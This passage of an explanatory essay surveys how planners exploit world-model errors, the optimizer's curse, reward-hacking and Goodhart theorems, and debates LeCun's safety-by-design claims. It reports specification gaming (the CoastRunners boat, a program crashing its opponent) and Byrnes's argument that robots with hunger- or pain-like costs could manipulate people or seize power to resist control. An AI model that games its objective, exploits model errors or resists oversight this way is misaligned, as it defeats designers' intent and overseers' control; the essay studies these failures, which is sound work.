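The adjusted rates come from the same runs. In 56% of the episodes, the cube started close enough to its target that the arm would have succeeded without moving. The adjusted rate subtracts these 56 points and measures how much of the remaining 44 the planner achieved. For PLDM before correction, that is (85.3 − 56)/44, or 66.6%.

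Sommer and Schilling report that, with LeWorldModel, missed grasps that the model had predicted would succeed became much less common. This may not explain all the gains in the table, because the extra episodes also gave the models more general experience of the task. On the separate tasks, PLDM rose from 83.3% after one round to 90.3% after two, but the second round made LeWorldModel very slightly worse. The researchers say they still can't tell when exploitation will return.

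RP1 planned well despite exploitation. Before any correction, it outperformed every other planner in the comparison. The best of the others succeeded in 80.0% of episodes with LeWorldModel and 75.3% with PLDM. A system can be the best available at its task and still fail systematically in a way that its overall success rate does not reveal.

### Short plans and abstract plans

In some tasks, researchers have looked for exploitation and found little. *Dream-MPC* (2026) introduces a planner that adjusts its actions step by step to raise the predicted return. When the task was to swing a two-link pendulum upright, the planner's predicted returns were close to those it achieved, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to planning only a short time ahead and replanning at every step, and it warns that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

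Prediction errors accumulate over longer plans. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) puts the useful limit for Dreamer-type models at around 15 to 20 steps, depending on the environment. LeCun proposes planning long tasks at several levels.

Schiewer and colleagues built an agent with two such levels. The upper level used its own world model to choose goals, and the lower level tried to reach them. The agent worked, but its final scores were no better than those of conventional methods. They identify exploitation of the upper level's model as a central obstacle. One experimental design can't show that hierarchical planning will always have this problem, but it does show that planning at a more abstract level does not by itself make a model safe to search.

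### Remedies and what they cost

One common remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random values and receive the data in a different order. Their predictions tend to differ more where data is scarce. A planner can average the predictions, so that one network's overestimate of a plan's reward has less effect. In Lutter and colleagues' experiments, ensembles doubled the reward in the cup task for one type of model and raised it by up to 20% in the other tasks that the planner could do. Using more than five networks helped little, and each extra network requires more computation for training and planning. Some plans made with ensembles still had the ball passing through the cup, and the researchers conclude that ensembles aren't enough to prevent exploitation. The networks can share a mistake because they all learn from the same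 data.

A stricter method makes the planner pessimistic about whatever the model is unsure of. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u measures the model's uncertainty about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets its weight. MOReL, from the same year, treats highly uncertain transitions as dead ends. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes their shared principle as accounting for the model's errors instead of treating all its predictions as equally reliable.

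In the earlier example with 100 plans, a penalty of more than 8 on the unfamiliar plan would have stopped the robot from choosing it. The same penalty would have ruled out an unfamiliar plan whose true cost was 2. Pessimism therefore limits an agent's ability to do new things, which is much of what people want a world model for. The penalty also depends on the uncertainty estimate u, so it has little effect when the model's prediction is wrong but u is small.

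Short plans and frequent replanning limit how far errors accumulate. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that an agent that plans when it makes each decision inherits the model's errors again at every step. Replanning corrects the robot's position without changing the model, so if the model predicts that the ball will go through the cup, the planner can keep trying that. A short plan also relies more on the critic's estimate of what happens after the plan ends, which can also be wrong.

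In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Arumugam, Abel and colleagues tried restricting the planner. Jiang and colleagues had found in 2015 that an agent with an imperfect model can do better in the real environment if it plans with a lower discount factor, giving less weight to the distant future. Arumugam and colleagues repeated this result in small random environments with ten states. A middle value of the discount factor worked best, and the best value rose as the model learned from more data. Making the planner assume that some of its actions would be random had a very similar effect.

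They also tested the effect of policy size in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft gently. They trained a world model on 40,000 episodes, then trained policies inside it with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Averaged over 40 runs, bigger policies kept scoring higher in the model. In the real game, scores fell once the policies had more than about 250 units. Pan and colleagues often found a similar pattern when they trained larger networks on flawed rewards.

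A bound explains why restricting the planner can help. Let V(p) be the real value of policy p, and V̂(p) its value according to the model. If the planner picks the policy that the model rates highest among those it may consider, the value it loses compared with the best possible policy is at most

[V(best policy) − V(best allowed policy)] + 2 × max |V(p) − V̂(p)|

where the maximum covers all the allowed policies. Allowing more policies can only shrink the first part, because the best allowed policy gets better. It can only increase the second part, because a larger set may contain a policy about which the model is badly wrong. The best restriction lies somewhere between, and designers can find it only by measuring real performance.

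All of these methods work around the model's errors. Retraining on real failures, as Sommer and Schilling did, removes some of these errors, but it requires letting the agent fail first. Failures with a simulated cube do little harm, but they are far less acceptable in aviation or health care, where LeCun's company hopes to use world models.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes a way to correct a world model without new failures or demonstrations. People watch two clips generated by the model and say which is more physically realistic. The method uses the same formula as Christiano and colleagues' work on learning rewards from human preferences, but replaces a clip's reward with the log of the probability the model assigned to the clip's events. Training then makes the model assign higher probability to realistic events. The method concentrates the comparisons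 on states where an ensemble's predictions differ.

When people judge clips of an agent, the question they are asked matters a great deal. Suppose one clip shows an agent walking round a wall in seven steps and another shows it going through the wall in three. People asked which agent does the task better may prefer the second clip, which would reinforce the exploit, while people asked to judge realism would reject that clip.

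In a 10-by-10 maze, a model trained on a small set of recordings predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. After 1,600 comparisons, its accuracy rose to 97.2% with RENEW and to 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly over the maze. RENEW's gain was smaller on the largest maze, 20 by 20, where accuracy rose from 87.9% to 94.9%. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the model, while evenly spread comparisons made it worse.

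These results are early, and the comparisons were made by a program that knew the correct answer, so they don't show how well people would do it. People easily notice an agent going through a wall, but Christiano and colleagues' evaluators could not tell from a video whether a robot hand was really holding an object. Models trained from scratch also needed about a million comparisons to learn as much as they could from 1,000 real transitions. The researchers measured how accurate the models became but did not check whether a planner then exploited their errors less.

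### Which errors does experience correct?

When the robot arm fails to grasp the cube, the next camera image shows the cube still on the table, although the model predicted that it would rise with the gripper. The attempt also fails by the system's own measure, because the cube is no nearer to its goal. Each such failure provides a training example that can make the model more accurate.

The boat in CoastRunners produced no such contradiction. Each lap confirmed that circling earned a high reward, and more experience could only have made the agent better at it. This is the main weakness in treating model exploitation as a preview of specification gaming. An agent that exploits an error in its model gets less reward than it predicted, while one that exploits a flawed reward function gets the reward it expected.

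A world model would not have stopped the boat from circling, however. Circling earned more points than finishing the course could, so a planner with a perfect model of the game, the score as its objective and a long enough horizon would rank circling above racing, and its predictions would be correct. This is a deduction from the rules of the game, and no experiment in this section tested it. Lutter and colleagues ran a planner that used the simulator itself as a perfect model, but they gave it ordinary task rewards rather than a deliberately flawed one.

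The closest experiment is another of Sommer and Schilling's tasks, in which an agent has to get from one room to another through a doorway. Judging plans by the distance between representations, as the V-JEPA 2 planner does, can mislead the agent when a wall separates it from the goal, because it may be near the goal and still have a long way to go.

When the planner used LeWorldModel and the goal was 100 steps away, a standard search method succeeded in 13.3% of episodes with distance as its objective and 73.0% with a learned critic that estimated the number of steps remaining. But with PLDM, the critic made little difference at that range (49.3%, compared with 52.0% for distance). In a task of moving a two-link arm to a target position, it lowered the same method's success with LeWorldModel from 98.7% to 88.0%.

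Sommer and Schilling also prove that better prediction can't guarantee a good distance measure. Suppose a model describes each state by two numbers. Goal A differs from the present state by 1 in the first number, and goal B differs by 2 in the second, so A is closer. Now multiply the first number by 10 throughout the model. Its predictions are as accurate as before, but A is now 10 units away and B is still 2. An objective based on an accurate model can therefore rank goals in the wrong order, and training the model on predictions would not reveal the error.

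This is still not specification gaming. The distance is zero only when the predicted state matches the goal, so a planner that looked far enough ahead would find the route through the doorway. Under the boat's objective, however, looking further ahead made circling more rewarding.

The two failures are also formally related. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that, for any case of model exploitation, one can construct a case of reward hacking with the same two policies, but the reverse does not hold. For instance, if a reward depends only on which button the agent presses, the agent's predictions about the world don't affect its choice, but the designer may still have rewarded the wrong button. Correcting the model can't help with flawed rewards of this kind.

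Experience does not correct every error in a model, either. RP1's world model was frozen while the planner used it, so the missed grasps would have continued if the researchers had not intervened. A correction can also come too late, as in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' example of a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving. And sometimes a failed prediction looks the same as a successful one, as when a robot's hand blocks the camera's view of an object it has failed to grasp.

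An agent with good sensors observes the actual next state after every action, so its world model can keep learning from those observations. People have to correct errors in the objective, because whether circling in a lagoon counts as winning a race depends on what the designers wanted.

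## Which failures follow from optimisation itself, whatever the architecture?

Suppose a planner compares several plans that are all worth 0. It can't observe their worth, so it estimates each one with a random error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then picks the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000, but the planner gets 0 every time. Picking the highest estimate tends to select the plan with the most favourable error, and a longer list of plans tends to contain a more favourable one.

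Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in business decisions. It doesn't depend on the source of the errors, which in a planner might be the world model, the critic or a cost function that omits something the designers care about. A model-free agent that picks the action with the highest learned value makes the same kind of choice, usually among fewer options.

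The proof takes two steps, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let V be a plan's estimate and μ its true value. The "chosen" plan has the highest estimate, and the "best" plan has the highest true value. Then

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The left-hand inequality holds because no plan is truly worth more than the best plan, and the right-hand inequality holds because no plan has a higher estimate than the chosen plan. The last expression is the error for a single fixed plan, which averages 0, so the error for the chosen plan averages 0 or more.

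### How much does the planner overestimate?

If errors are normally distributed, the overestimate grows slowly as the number of plans increases. The highest of n errors is near √(2 log n) standard deviations, minus a small correction that *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes* (Ma and Tian, 2025) gives exactly. Searching a million plans instead of a thousand raises the average highest error only from 3.2 to about 4.9 standard deviations. But very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. If a world model is wildly wrong about a few unfamiliar plans, a wider search can raise the overestimate much faster.

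The overestimate shrinks when the plans really do differ in value. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three plans worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. Their original figures were too low because of a mistake in the simulation. These are the corrected ones, from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*:

| Gap between plans (Δ) | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best plan |
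|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A planner can overestimate a plan without losing anything by choosing it. When the gap is 0, the planner overestimates the most but loses nothing, because every plan is equally good. When the gap is 1, it loses 1 or 2 points in about a quarter of its decisions, which is still far better than choosing at random. The curse implies that a planner will be too optimistic about its choice, but not that it would have done better by searching less.

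Errors that affect every plan equally do no harm either. A world model that makes every route look a minute too short still ranks the routes correctly. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the planner has a 75% chance of picking an overestimated plan, because it does so whenever at least one estimate is too high. If both plans share the same error, the chance is 50%, and the overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average.

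Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what plans are usually worth. Suppose true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate's error has the same standard deviation, the planner should halve the estimate, so a plan estimated at 3.2 is probably worth about 1.6. Halving every estimate corrects the planner's expectations without changing its choice. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, a familiar plan estimated at 1.5, with an error of 0.5, shrinks to 1.2, while an unfamiliar plan estimated at 2, with an error of 2, shrinks to 0.4. MOPO's penalty on uncertain predictions has a similar effect.

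Ben-Haim objects that the planner must get these probabilities from somewhere. One answer is to estimate them from the whole set of plans with hierarchical Bayesian methods. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used such methods, as did a similar paper a year later. Such estimation may work for errors in a world model, which experience can reveal, but is much harder for errors in the objective.

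### Is any imperfect reward safe to optimise?

A flawed reward doesn't behave like random noise. The CoastRunners score overrated circling every time, so averaging more estimates would not have helped. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward could lead an agent astray at all. They call a true reward and a proxy "hackable", for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

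J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. An agent that switches from π to π′ gains proxy reward and loses true reward. Ties don't count, so an unhackable proxy may ignore a difference between two policies but never reverses one.

Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean and collects a reward for each.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
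|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No choice of rooms reverses the ranking |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic outscores the other two rooms by 1 to 0, but they are truly worth 2 and it is worth 1 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are truly worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen by 2 to 1, but they are truly worth 2.5 and it is worth 3 |

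The last two rows use the same proxy. A designer who isn't sure whether a clean kitchen is worth 2 or 3 can't tell whether that proxy is safe.

The safe cases disappear if the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy in the first row ignores the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

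Skalse and colleagues prove this for any environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an "open set", which means a policy and all others whose action probabilities differ only slightly from its own. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

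The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the reward supplying the weights. Each reward therefore has a direction in which return rises fastest, like the uphill direction in a sloping field. Suppose the true reward is 1 point for each metre north, and the proxy gives 2 points for each metre east and 1 for each metre north. Someone who walks a metre west and a metre north gains 1 true point and loses 1 proxy point. A path that raises one reward and lowers the other exists unless both rewards point in exactly the same direction.

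The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that rarely act at random, because those sets also contain open sets. The proof does not depend on how the agent finds its policy or how the environment works, so it applies equally to a planner with a perfect world model and a model-free agent.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. For any true reward and almost any finite set, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. Just before the reversal, the two policies tie, and the reward at that point is the proxy, since it ignores a difference between policies without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the result slightly by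 requiring that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line.

For a planner that chooses from a fixed list of 100 plans, this exception to the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists. A designer would need to know a good deal about the true ranking to recognise it.

A designer may want a reward for clean floors that leaves out the rest of human values. Skalse and colleagues also conclude that if those broader values are the true reward, the narrow one is a proxy, and some way of getting cleaner floors will be worse overall. An objective-driven system's task cost is narrow in the same sense.

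### Wrong models misrank plans too

The proof about rewards doesn't carry over directly to world models. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, but changing one transition probability affects everything that happens afterwards, so the return doesn't change in proportion. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* avoids this problem by using the idea of a value inversion, which occurs when two ways of valuing policies rank the same two policies in strictly opposite orders. The two valuations may use different rewards or different world models.

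The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some small change raises one value and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change form an inversion. If no such change exists anywhere, both values always increase in the same direction, and the paper proves that they then rank all policies identically. Therefore, on any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial ways of valuing policies either agree on every ranking or have an inversion. Two special cases are the theorem of Skalse and colleagues and the result that almost any imperfect world model is exploitable.

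The exception for finite sets does not extend to errors in the model. The paper gives an example in which the conditions that guarantee a safe imperfect reward do not guarantee a safe imperfect model, and it leaves open which conditions would. Restricting a planner to a short list of plans may therefore protect it less against errors in its model than against errors in its objective.

Designers may not mind small inversions, so the paper also defines a tolerance ε. An inversion exceeds the tolerance only if one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model. Let δ be the model's largest error, meaning the most probability it puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no inversion exceeds the tolerance as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes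 into account, is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of 1, the most reward an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest model error (δ) | Safe horizon in steps | Tolerance as a share of the largest possible return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1% |

Cutting the model's error from 0.01 to 0.0001 extends the safe horizon from 11 steps to 101. The gain is limited partly because a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the possible return grows. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the largest possible return, the same formula gives an increase from about 12 steps to about 1,112.

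These conditions are demanding for a learned model. A player needs about 24,000 actions to get a diamond in Minecraft, and a guarantee over that many steps with a tolerance of 1 would require an error below two in a billion. The formula also uses the largest error rather than the average, so a model that is completely wrong about one action in one state has a δ of 1 and a safe horizon of two steps, however accurate it is elsewhere. World models that predict a successful grasp when the gripper has missed may come close to this.

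However, the guarantee covers the worst case. Beyond the safe horizon, at least one model with that error has an inversion larger than the tolerance, but a particular planner's model may not.

### What happens to things the objective leaves out?

Designers often leave something out of an objective because it is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this flaw in a simple model. In the model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing at once. A robot's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising the objective's value as far as the resource limits allow.

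Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true utility is A + B + C + D. To represent users' limited attention, A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so the system maximises A + B.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The objective is 2 and the true utility is 16. If the system shifts resources evenly, all four attributes reach 5, which raises the objective to 10 and the true utility to its maximum of 20. But the objective can still rise. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system stops when revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and the other two are 0. The objective and the true utility are then both about 14.1, so the true utility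 is lower than at the start.

Each further cut in well-being gains less revenue. At first, lowering well-being from 7 to 6 frees enough resources to raise revenue from 1 to 3.7. At the end, lowering well-being from 1 to 0 raises revenue only from 7 to 7.07. The system makes both trades because its objective doesn't include well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any such incomplete objective eventually pushes true utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world to an extreme in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people. Second, something the objective omits must be able to get bad enough to lower utility that far. In the example above, the floor at zero limits the damage. The result holds for every optimisation algorithm that can keep raising the objective to its limit.

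This proof relies mostly on competition for resources. A robot that carries one mug across a kitchen uses few resources that people need for anything else, and it stops when it reaches the table. The theorem is more relevant to a system that runs for a long time and controls a large share of something scarce, such as users' attention.

Two remedies follow from the same model. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in its objective is a real gain, but the robot would have to know what those attributes are. Alternatively, people can regularly revise the objective to cover whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees an improvement at each stage if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. LeCun's rule that training must never alter the intrinsic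 cost is compatible with regular revision, since engineers could still rewrite the cost themselves, and the guaranteed improvement gives them a reason to keep doing so.

### Why can a useful proxy turn harmful?

The recommendation system's true utility rose before it fell, which is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this pattern occurs in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random, made ten proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, and computed policies that optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

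Karwowski and colleagues computed these policies with value iteration, a planning method that uses the environment's exact transition probabilities instead of learning by trial and error. Unlike the model-free record, their experiments therefore provide direct evidence that a flawed reward can cause this failure even when the world model is perfect. The failure did not occur in about four-fifths of the experiments, but that doesn't show how often it will happen in practice, because real designers don't choose their rewards at random.

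The field with two slopes helps explain the fall. The true reward still counts metres north, and the proxy still gives 2 points for each metre east and 1 for each metre north. A walker who follows the proxy heads north-east, and both rewards rise. She then reaches a fence that runs 1 metre south for every 2 metres east. Each such stretch gains her 3 proxy points, so she follows the fence and loses true reward. The fence represents the limits on what any policy can achieve in a real environment. Stronger optimisation takes an agent further along these limits, where the agent may have to change direction several times. In additional experiments, shortsighted agents suffered less from the problem.

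An agent can avoid the fall by stopping early, if its designers know roughly how far the proxy's direction might differ from the true one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the angle between the two is at most θ, the agent should stop when its proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the field, the steepest gain is about 2.24 points per metre, and the gain along the fence is about 1.34. With θ set to the true angle, about 63 degrees, the threshold is about 2.0, so the walker stops at the fence. If the designers had thought the angle was at most 30 degrees, the threshold would have been about 1.1, and she would have kept going.

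This rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop optimisation before any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. For a planner, stopping early would mean accepting a good plan instead of searching for the best one.

### From a misranked pair to an actual failure

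A misranked pair of policies does no harm if the agent never has to choose between them. In the last row of the cleaning table, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning both the attic and the bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen. A robot with enough time still gets the highest proxy reward by cleaning all three rooms, which is also the best outcome. It makes the wrong choice only if it has time to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, but not all three.

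The definition also counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and true rewards. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing agent could in principle solve climate change, which would earn it little proxy reward but a lot of true reward. This makes the pair of rewards hackable, but an agent learning to wash dishes will never find that policy. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". This fits the results of Pan and colleagues, whose nine flawed proxies probably all misranked some pair of policies, although larger networks reduced the true reward for only five of them.

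The theorems about misranking also don't show that the loss is large, because an inversion counts even if the agent loses only a millionth of a point. The safe horizon gives only an upper bound on the size of inversions, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's finding of unlimited losses depends on their assumptions about resources.

The theorems also measure harm only as lost reward or utility within the modelled environment. They don't show that an agent with a flawed objective would resist correction or cause damage beyond its task. Skalse and colleagues mention the argument that power-seeking agents could turn a slightly wrong reward into a catastrophe, but note that nobody had rigorously established it. Their proofs and those about world models also assume a finite number of states, whereas a robot arm moving through continuous space has infinitely many.

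None of these results covers goal misgeneralization. They concern what can happen when an agent optimises a given objective, whereas the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests viewing such an agent as exploiting its training environment, which is a faulty model of the environment it meets later, but the paper proves nothing about this case. The theorems describe what can happen when a planner minimises a wrongly learned cost function, but not how likely it was to learn the wrong one.

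## Would explicit costs and guardrails prevent these failures?

LeCun thinks engineers can make objective-driven systems safe in a way they can't with language models. LeCun (2024) wrote in *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, that such systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He used almost the same words in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

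### The case for safety by design

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples or ratings of good answers. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that fine-tuning can cover the common questions but never the many unusual ones, where the model may produce nonsense. He was talking about competence, but the same gap affects safety, because a model may also behave badly when given a prompt it wasn't trained on.

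His Harvard slides add a calculation. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer would be correct only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, so it probably overstates the problem. LeCun concludes from the calculation that nobody can fix these models without a major redesign.

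In an objective-driven system, engineers could discourage an outcome by adding a cost term, which would affect the next plan. To stop the CoastRunners boat from catching fire, however, OpenAI would have had to change the reward and retrain the agent. A planner also checks its plans before acting on them, whereas OpenAI learned that the boat was circling by watching it.

In LeCun's design, the guardrail objectives never change, and they apply at every level of a hierarchical plan. He says they can make a system "safe by construction", but he doesn't expect engineers to get them right at the first attempt. He would address the alignment problem (making AI systems do what people intend) through trial and error in sandboxes. He adds that people already know how to design objectives for "human and superhuman entities", because they do this when they make laws. Digital Watch's *Steering the future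 of AI* reports that he has compared the risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation keep safe.

LeCun does not think greater intelligence would make these systems hard to control. In the Harvard slides, he calls the fear of a robot takeover a mistaken projection of human nature onto machines, because even in people, intelligence does not go together with a desire to dominate. In the interview, he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be smarter than the scientist they work for, and says "we will still be their boss".

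The comparison with aircraft works well for individual parts, such as a camera or a battery, but less well for the planner. A planner searches through many possible actions for the lowest cost, so it can find rare errors, whereas a wing doesn't search for untested loads. The comparison with law fits better but is less reassuring. Companies look for loopholes in tax law, and legislators close them after someone has used them. This works as long as the legislators can see what happened and still have the power to change the rules.

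In 2024, LeCun listed learning cost modules and preventing bad plans where the world model is uncertain among the unsolved problems. The failures of early deep reinforcement learning agents could affect each part of his design differently.

| Part of the system | Older failure that could recur | What the design changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written cost | Specification gaming | Engineers can read the cost and change it without retraining a policy |
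| Learned cost or critic | Goal misgeneralization | Engineers can test it separately from the rest of the system |
| World model | Model exploitation, including plans that break a guardrail undetected | Experience can correct wrong predictions |
| Goal supplied at run time | Pursuit of the wrong reading of an ambiguous goal | Training contains no reward that could teach a policy the wrong goal |
| Fast policy | Goal misgeneralization | The planner can take over, if the system recognises that it needs to |

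### Hand-written costs

Hand-written costs are open to specification gaming. Suppose the robot carrying the mug of tea has a guardrail cost of 10 for coming within half a metre of an animal, and the dog is lying in the only doorway. The robot could scare the dog away by making a loud noise from a metre away. The guardrail assigns no cost to this, so the planner may choose it. Engineers could add a cost for frightening animals, but they would have to think of it beforehand and define fright in terms the system can compute.

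Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, cites the record of specification gaming as direct evidence about planners. One of his examples came from evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning. A graduate student used it to produce a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default.

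Byrnes also argues that even if a more intelligent system understood what its programmers meant, that understanding would not change its choice. The search compares plans by their computed cost, and no step in it refers to the programmers' intentions. The world model could correctly predict that they would object to the noise, and the plan would still have the lowest cost.

In his 2023 response to LeCun's position paper, Byrnes argued more specifically that three of the intrinsic costs LeCun suggests for a robot could work against human control. These are equivalents of hunger (a low battery), pain (such as excessive force or heat) and curiosity. His argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources, keep itself running and prevent changes to its goals. If a robot has a cost for a low battery and predicts that people may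 not recharge it, it has a reason to talk them into doing so, or to secure a power supply it can use without permission. A robot that avoids pain has a reason to stop people from causing it, and a curious robot has a reason to look for new experiences that people won't provide.

Engineers might remove these three terms, but Byrnes replies that a system may need curiosity to learn, and that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. They might instead treat the system well, since people with drives like hunger and pain often make good colleagues. Byrnes answers that people also have kindness, friendship and respect for norms, and a system without such motives might cooperate only while cooperation served its other goals.

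This argument depends on how far ahead the planner looks and how much its world model covers. A robot that plans three steps across a kitchen can't reason about whether its owners will recharge it next week. The V-JEPA 2 robot, whose only objective is to match a picture, couldn't either. The criticism therefore concerns the complete architecture LeCun hopes to build, with long plans and models of human behaviour, and existing experiments don't test that criticism.

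### Learned costs and the critic

LeCun also suggests costs that are low when people nearby are happy. Nobody knows how to write a formula that detects happiness in camera images, so engineers would probably train a network to do it. Byrnes sketches one way to train it, though he acknowledges that LeCun may have something else in mind. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether the robot is interacting with people, whether they are feeling joy, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. Engineers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

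Such a cost would be fixed, as LeCun requires, but it would not be explicit like a half-metre limit, because nobody could read it and see which situations it rates highly. Byrnes imagines a system that straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, until they praise it for keeping the drip running. The network might give this the highest scores for company, joy and praise, and detect no pain. He presents this as one of a vast number of odd cases the network could get wrong, not as a prediction.

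He identifies two separate problems of generalisation. The score network has to generalise from the frames people rated to everything the robot may later encounter. The critic then has to generalise from intrinsic costs the system has experienced to the costs of future plans. An error in the score network resembles a flawed reward, while an error in the critic resembles goal misgeneralization. In the CoinRun experiment, the critic assigned a high value to the end wall whether or not a coin was there, which shows how the second kind of error could arise.

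The planner's search makes both problems worse because it looks for situations with unusually low cost. In one of Byrnes's examples, a system finds that videos of happy people trigger its score network. It starts editing such videos and discovers that certain textures push the score far higher than any real person does. In another, the system considers a wide range of new plans, and the search selects a strange one that the critic badly overrates.

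This effect has experimental support. In 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka searched for images that maximised the output of a trained image classifier. Byrnes notes that the results are bizarre even when the search has to keep neighbouring pixels similar, and that they look like random static without that restriction. A classifier can be accurate on photographs and still give its highest score to something that is not a picture of anything. How often a planner would run into such errors depends on how freely it can choose its situation, and a robot arm has far less freedom than someone editing an image pixel by pixel.

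A penalty for unfamiliar situations might help. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he warns that the obvious versions would prevent a system from learning new things or doing research. Designers of pessimistic planners face the same trade-off when they penalise uncertain predictions.

In his July 2026 post, Byrnes describes another gap. In most versions of model-based reinforcement learning, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered does not influence what the agent currently seeks, because the critic has not been trained on its effects. A sufficiently capable agent might therefore delete that part before it ever mattered. LeCun's design should suffer less from this because its planner computes the intrinsic cost directly for every predicted state. A robot that has never been near a fire would still assign a high cost to a plan that ends in one. The gap remains for consequences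 beyond the end of the plan, which the system can only judge using the critic's estimate.

### What if the cost function doesn't see pixels?

Readers of Byrnes's 2023 critique objected that he was wrong about the input to the intrinsic cost. In LeCun's architecture, the intrinsic cost would receive internal representations from the perception module and world model, rather than raw video. A texture that fools a network trained on pixels might leave these representations unchanged.

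Byrnes accepted that this could make the score network's errors less severe, but he argued that both generalisation problems would remain and that labelling could become harder. For example, if someone feels physically well but is deeply distressed, the representation may emphasise either fact, and people would have to work out which before deciding whether its cost should be high or low.

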